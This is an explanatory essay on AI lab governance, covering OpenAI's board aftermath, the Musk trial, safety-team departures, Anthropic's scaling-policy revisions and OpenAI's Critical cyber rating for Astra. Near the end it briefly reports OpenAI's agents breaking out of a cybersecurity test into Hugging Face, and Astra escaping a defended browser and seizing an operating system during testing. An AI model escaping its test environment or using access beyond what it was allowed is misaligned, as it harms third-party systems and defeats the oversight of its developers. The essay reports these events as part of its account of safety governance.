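Altman also made concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by technology executive Bret Taylor as chair and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his seat back at first, and Altman accepted an independent review. Microsoft received a seat as a non-voting observer. Altman and Taylor announced these terms to the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, and Altman said that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee.

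WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm judged the board's original announcement accurate and found that the directors had expected to reduce management problems and had not foreseen a crisis. It faulted them for acting hastily, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." This finding stops short of clearing him, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and the firm had accepted that the board was free to decide.

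The new directors expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. They elected three more members, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, whose experience was in charity, corporate law and consumer technology, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Campbell worried that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. The hotline might bring evidence like Murati's to the board sooner, although the old board had struggled with how to use evidence it already had.

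### What the nonprofit controls after 2025

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation in the October 2025 restructuring, and Microsoft holds 27%, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The deal also gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI.

Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in this deal, and in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Altman told the jury he didn't believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. He is surely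 right, though the directors in 2023 hadn't complained of a shortage of money.

The foundation owns 26% of the company and could easily be outvoted as an ordinary shareholder. It keeps control through its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation would have to replace those directors before it could remove a chief executive they supported. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be replacing themselves. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both organizations and asked whether he could fire himself, Altman said he had "no present intent of doing so."

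The foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, may be more useful in practice than the power to dismiss a leader, because employees would have less reason to revolt over a delayed model than over a dismissal. The committee would still depend on executives to tell it accurately what a model can do and which tests it has passed. The directors of 2023 said they couldn't rely on Altman for that kind of information.

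### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up a sum that news reports put at $150 billion or as much as $180 billion. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* noted that the money would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk was angry because he had failed to get control himself. He had also founded a competitor, xAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI lost its leaders.

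Sutskever helped both sides in the three-week trial in Oakland. He supported Musk's claim that Altman was the wrong person to lead such a company. But he also said that Musk had never negotiated any special promises when he gave his money, and that the founders had agreed they needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The old emails probably hurt his case, since they show he knew of plans for a for-profit company years before he sued.

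Because the claims were too late, the jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. The verdict left the restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI's leaders had met their obligations to the charity. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, since the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

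## Safety teams inside the labs and why they left

Four months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the company announced a gentler way to handle its internal split. It would keep building, but the people who worried about the result would get their own team, a large budget and a leader senior enough to argue for them. Other labs have made similar arrangements, which let worried researchers study the strongest models and help managers keep valuable staff and answer outsiders' questions about safety.

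A safety team inside a lab depends on the lab's managers for its computers, its permission to publish and its existence. Google's ethics researchers ran into this problem before OpenAI's researchers did.

### Google's ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied the social harms of AI. In 2020 they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the language models that Google and its rivals were making larger every year. They argued that training these models used a lot of energy, that the models learned from more web text than anyone could properly check for bias, and that readers would mistake fluent writing for understanding. They wanted developers to weigh these problems before building a larger model.

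Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean told staff that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had submitted it for internal review only a day before it was due.

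More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru.

The paper came fairly close to arguing for waiting, though it was about present harm to people rather than loss of control over future AI. Google's executives privately took some of the same concerns seriously, since they were refusing to release Shazeer and De Freitas's chatbot partly on grounds of fairness. They seem to have been more willing to act on such warnings inside the company than to let their researchers publish them.

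### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. Developers aligned models by having people judge their answers, and Sutskever and Leike wrote that this would stop working once the models were much smarter than the people judging them.

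The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behavior and for problems inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. Sutskever and Leike wanted to solve the main technical problems in four years.

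This plan assumed that OpenAI would continue its capabilities research, because an automated researcher would need a very capable model. The announcement gave the team no power to delay or block a release. That month, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that a company with such fears should stop.

The plan also required a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

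The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded. They fixed the amount in July 2023, while OpenAI's total computing kept growing. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the first year of the promise, and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in all. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units, which is 0.5% of 4,000. In general, if use grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed yearly amount that starts as a share s of the total falls to

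s / gᵗ⁻¹

in year t. The growth rate here is invented, but tripling isn't far-fetched, since Brockman testified that OpenAI's spending on computing would triple between 2025 and 2026.

Nobody told the team how to count the 20%, according to a source who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The source listed several possible readings. On the same assumptions as before, they would give the team these shares of OpenAI's computing:

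| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 units a year for three years, then 15.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power until 2026 and still kept its promise. Waiting would also have made the promise easier to keep, because 15.5 units would be less than 1% of the final year's computing power.

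### What the team received

A half-dozen sources told Kahn that the Superalignment team's total computing never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the team existed for only about ten months. At an even pace over four years, it would have been due about a fifth of the promised computing by then. OpenAI had also promised the computing to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." Superalignment was its main bet but not the only team involved, so OpenAI could have counted some work done elsewhere.

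The refusals are better evidence. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" computing in between. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the decisions, and Mira Murati was among those who made them. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing prevented its more ambitious projects. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

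Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right, since Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and the sources agreed that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its budget. The promise to the team therefore seems to have depended on Sutskever's standing with Altman, which made it less reliable.

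### Two resignations and a reply

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he was leaving for a project of his own. In his farewell statement, he said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial." He also praised Altman, Brockman, Murati and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist. His sworn testimony the next year about Altman's honesty is hard to reconcile with that endorsement.

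Leike explained his resignation on May 17. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point." He complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." PYMNTS quoted him as writing that OpenAI had to become a "safety-first AGI company."

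Leike complained that safety work was losing the competition for money and attention at a company he still expected to build AGI. He urged the remaining employees to change its culture and told them he was counting on them. He didn't ask OpenAI to stop training models or withdraw one.

Altman and Brockman answered the next day in a statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints in full. They thanked Leike and listed what OpenAI had done, including its work on releasing GPT-4 safely and its Preparedness Framework, but didn't mention the 20%. They wrote that future systems would need much more safety work and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines."

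They also wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward." Kahn took this as a shift toward testing the models OpenAI was developing and away from preparing for much stronger ones. There is a reasonable case for this shift, because researchers can check their ideas on a model they already have. But the Superalignment team had also planned to experiment on current models, and its complaint was that it had too few chips to do so.

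OpenAI disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members they would move to other jobs in the company. According to Quartz, OpenAI told Wired that other research groups would absorb the team's work. About ten days later, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, to make recommendations on all its projects. Fortune (2024) said the committee had the same job as the old team, but a committee that reviews decisions can't replace 25 people doing research. Altman left the committee that September, and it now has the power to halt a release.

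### The price of criticism

The week of Leike's resignation, Vox revealed why so few former employees had criticized OpenAI. People who left had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or admit that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and later spoke out, they could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many employees, those shares were worth far more than their savings.

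Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." He expected his refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that former employees could ask him to change their agreements. Vox then published company documents he had signed that let OpenAI cancel shares. He may have signed them without noticing this, as executives often do with long documents, but he was at least responsible for them.

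Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and was releasing them from the promise not to criticize it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. That left few people bound by the terms. Because of those terms, an employee's polite goodbye before May 2024 is weak evidence of what the person thought of OpenAI. Kahn's sources said they spoke anonymously partly because they feared for their shares.

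On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and 2 from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI employees. The letter argued that AI companies knew much more than the public about the risks of their systems, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of those risks didn't involve breaking the law.

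The signers asked companies to make four commitments:

- Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking their shares.
- To give staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
- To let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

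Companies would find the last commitment the hardest to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. Yet the first three would do little good if a company could ignore every report. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. In 2025, California made part of the letter's proposal law through SB 53. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It does not give employees a general right to tell the public.

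### Closed, moved or renamed

Since 2024, news reports have described many changes to OpenAI's safety staff as departures or closures. These changes differed in what happened to the team and its members.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Disbanded it | About 25 moved to other jobs; both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Disbanded it | Economists moved to the chief economist, others to various teams; the leader left |
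| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Disbanded it | Six or seven moved to other teams; the leader became "chief futurist" and left that summer |
| Safety systems, July 2026 | Kept it and put it under a research executive | The leader left; a colleague took over for the time being |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Disputed | The Financial Times reported a breakup; OpenAI denied it |

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for what it was building, but OpenAI didn't have to act on the advice. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, according to Quartz. Obsolete's *End of an Era* noted that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that he treated whether the labs would be ready in time as a separate question. He also said he wanted more freedom to publish.

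Moving people to other jobs preserves their skills but can end the work they were doing. Rosie Campbell, who was on Brundage's team, testified in 2026 that its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she would not be included in a count of people OpenAI dismissed.

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, which was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission, in September 2024, on the day Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had reassigned the team's seven employees and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. According to Çıtak (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the team had six or seven people, who would do similar work in their new roles. Because the team was so small, closing it may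 have mattered less for the work itself than for whether anyone still had the job of asking if a plan served the mission.

### How many people left

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left within several months. This is the most widely repeated count, but Kokotajlo had himself left in protest, and the count depends on who is considered safety staff. Many people at OpenAI worked on making ChatGPT safe for its current users but didn't belong to the groups that worried about AGI. Kahn's report in May provides some support, since his sources knew of at least six safety researchers from various teams who had recently left, besides Sutskever and Leike.

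OpenAI was losing other people too. Only three of its 11 founders remained by September 2024, and one of them, Brockman, was on leave. Of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers that Brundage had helped write in 2019 and 2020, five still worked there when he left. If those departures had come at a steady rate over five years, OpenAI would have lost about 30% of the group each year, which is much slower than losing half of a group in several months. The comparison is rough because several of those authors had left to found Anthropic and so weren't typical employees either.

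Fortune (2024) described critics who thought AGI was decades away and that a fixation on its dangers would lead to laws that stifled useful AI. They would not have minded the losses, since on their view OpenAI was right to move researchers toward the products people were using. Those products also needed safety work, and Fortune (2024) reported that staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. It also reported that Murati often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the company's commercial side.

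### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's safety leaders left in greater numbers in the summer of 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure the same month. By mid-August, Achiam had left too, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported these departures alongside those of the company's second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer, all within about a month. One source called the changes an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Fidji Simo, the second-in-command, had been on medical leave. The safety leaders' exits therefore partly reflected wider turnover, and none of the four is on record as leaving to protest a particular model.

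The departures came at a damaging time for OpenAI. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and Wired reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were going through a messy reorganization. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its training in August. If he is right, the risk that safety staff will leave gives them some influence, even without a formal veto.

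When Heidecke left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

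When safety and model development are combined, safety staff can influence a model earlier because they work alongside the people training it. The danger is that one executive is now responsible for both progress and caution. When the two conflict, she can decide without anyone above her learning of the disagreement. A separate head of safety could at least raise it with the chief executive.

It is less clear what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team at the end of July and divided its work among other groups. On August 18 OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both may be describing the same change, because a company can keep a team's name while moving most of its work elsewhere.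 It matters more whether the people who measure a model's dangers report to someone who isn't responsible for launching it.

### Resignations at Anthropic and xAI

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values truly guide actions, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. He did not name a model or decision he objected to. His plans included writing poetry. The letter is evidence of strain at Anthropic, but it is too general to show that the company had overruled its safety staff.

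Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and careers, and she objected that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit that information. Her objection was about how to make money from a system already in use, rather than whether to build a stronger one.

Two of xAI's co-founders announced that week that they were leaving, without publicly citing safety, and Elon Musk then reorganized the company. News reports presented all these exits as one wave of alarm, though Axios' *AI+* (2026) added that most people at the labs were still optimistic that they could steer the technology. Of that week's departures, only Sharma's had much to do with the dangers of advanced AI, and he gave other reasons too.

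### Where they went

Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work less than two weeks after explaining his resignation. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of Leike's responsibilities, followed in August 2024. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. He left Anthropic about six months later. These moves gave an OpenAI competitor more safety expertise and helped it build and sell better models.

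Others went to organizations that don't train frontier models. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit, in 2021. Mitchell joined Hugging Face. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, and Brundage went into nonprofit policy work. They could now criticize any lab freely, but they lost access to unreleased models and to the meetings where executives decide what to do with them.

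Sutskever still wanted to build superintelligence, but without the commercial pressure to please customers or ship products every few months. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company would sell nothing until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead.

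Investors gave the company $1 billion that September, or $100 million per employee by Fortune's calculation. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Meta tried to buy the company that year. When Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross, the chief executive, and Sutskever took over his role.

The plan removes the pressure to sell products only while investors are willing to wait. That $3 billion would have covered less than a month of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever has argued that the comparison is misleading, because the larger labs use much of their computing to serve customers while his company can use nearly all of its own for research. Devoting more of its computing to research helps, but it doesn't close a gap this large unless he also has better ideas.

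If Sutskever's company sells nothing before it reaches superintelligence, the public will have no weaker versions to learn from, which is the danger Altman described when he defended gradual release. Sutskever has moved some way toward Altman's view. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he now thought it more important for people to see powerful AI in stages and ahead of time, and that his company might change its plan to go straight to superintelligence.

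## Thresholds for stopping: Anthropic's withdrawn promise and OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking executives for more computing power, and the executives usually refused. A written threshold is an attempt to settle such arguments in advance. Before it has a dangerous model, a company decides which abilities would make one dangerous, how to test for them, and which safeguards it needs in order to continue. If a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are missing, work stops, even if executives want to continue.

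Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but its written threshold explains only part of what it did.

### Define, test, stop

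Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modeled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy had four steps:

1. Anthropic names an ability that would call for stronger safeguards, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. Staff test models for that ability at fixed intervals.
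3. If a model has the ability, Anthropic applies the next level's safeguards.
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic pauses development and deployment until they are.

The timing in the second step depended on the testing interval and a safety buffer. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. It wanted any model that passed to stay below the threshold even with six times the effective compute. The next test would then come in time, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. But nobody knew how to build a test that gave such reliable warning, and Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024.

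OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rates models on several dangers, including cyberattacks. Under the original version, a model rated "High" needed safeguards before release and a "Critical" one couldn't be released, according to Longterm Wiki. Good enough safeguards could lower a model's original rating. OpenAI changed the requirements in April 2025 so that, before release, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the danger. A Critical model needs them during development as well, so the rule can interrupt training as well as a launch.

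OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment. So at both companies, the executives who approve a finding are also the ones whose plans it would delay. Even so, a threshold narrows the argument by settling that a model's ability to design a weapon matters. People can still disagree about whether a particular model has that ability and whether the safeguards are good enough.

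### A promise with exceptions

Anthropic publicly presented its policy as a promise not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund show, the promise always had an exception. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

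That second exception nearly covered ordinary competition. OpenAI added a similar one in 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic also loosened the tests and standards, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is well short of the line, and tests every six months instead of every three |
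| 2.1, March 2025 | It drops a promise to define the next level's tests before it builds models at the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It withdraws the promise to pause |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for these changes. Testing every three months, for example, had left teams too little time to improve the tests. The reasons are believable, but versions 2.0 and 2.1 both left more to the judgment of whoever was in charge when a model arrived.

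In version 2.2, Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first applied that level, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by an insider would hardly affect that danger. That may be right, but the timing makes it look as if Anthropic fitted the standard to its own readiness.

Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that the old policy worked. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its biological weapons threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. The company had the required safeguards ready, and it still regards the pressure to build them as one of the policy's successes. No public evidence shows that the promise to pause ever stopped a training run.

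### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview. No public evidence connects the two events.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. For AI that could dramatically speed up research, it recommends that every developer be able to show that even a powerful state couldn't steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at that point are more modest and include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behavior. The company wrote that it couldn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

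Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments." A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's judgment of how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. It must cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they add significant risk.

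The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This is a useful check, because a company that wants to continue can always make that argument.

Anthropic says how it will respond to competitors in Appendix A of the policy. It defines a "highly capable" model there as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

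| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it does |
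| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise puts in writing what Bostrom called "burning lead". The second applies only if *all* the serious competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. None of the three requires a delay when several labs are close together and one of them is careless. OpenAI's charter had a similar gap, since a careless rival didn't qualify for OpenAI's help.

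Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. If Anthropic followed these rules, the directors must have approved version 3.0. The changelog describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite but doesn't record a vote.

### Was it a broken promise?

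Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Firstpost reported. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

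Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, gave a second reason for withdrawing the promise. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to spend heavily or stop, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Karnofsky also argued that the strictest security standard was not yet achievable. If he was right, a promise to stop until Anthropic met that standard could have meant stopping indefinitely.

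Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 in a list of charges against Anthropic. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker policy for complying with the law, with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed both changes for flexibility. His reply, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), also lists safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as its strict safeguards against biological misuse.

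Anthropic did not technically break its promise, because it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, and the 2024 exception might have let it continue anyway. But the withdrawal changed Anthropic's default. It used to start from strong safeguards and would have needed a reason to lower them, which it would have had to explain to the government. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or its competitors strengthen theirs too.

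Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. If Anthropic admits the danger in a Risk Report but carries on, the admission is unlikely to have the same effect. The second reason for the change has a similar drawback. If a company no longer has to stop when it crosses a line, it can be more honest about having crossed it, but the admission also has less effect.

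Still, the two ended up mildly in favor of version 3.0, after disliking it at first. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They thought the last option was the most honest. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and if they were right, the old promise had misled people for more than two years.

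The argument against pausing alone is weak when the pause is short, so Anthropic could have retained a promise to pause for a limited time. Version 3.0 contains no such promise. Williams and Freund suggested others that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed especially capable models.

### Moving the line for automated research

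Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April 2 and July 8. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) redefines two thresholds, including the one for automating AI research.

Before version 3.0, the first line for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the line crossed in either of two cases:

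- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily double the rate, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

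The new definition is more exact, and Anthropic can now check the second condition against its results instead of guessing what a model might do. But the first warning now comes when a model can do the work of the whole research staff, rather than that of one junior researcher. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements. A threshold between the two would have been useful, because Claude was already writing most of the company's new code.

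### OpenAI's first Critical model

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face. The company's framework had its first test at the Critical level on August 6, when OpenAI concluded from early tests of a different model, Astra, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

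A model is Critical under the framework if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI responded to its uncertainty by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extending monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said the company had told the government voluntarily.

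OpenAI's training pause is the clearest case of a written threshold changing what a frontier lab did. OpenAI had set the threshold years earlier, announced the finding within a day, and restricted work on a valuable model it had not yet released. But it made the finding itself and could have waited for firmer results.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system.

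### Two weeks, and longer for the largest run

OpenAI also stopped some work for reasons other than the finding about Astra. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused the use of its strongest models in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then checked the remaining work piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

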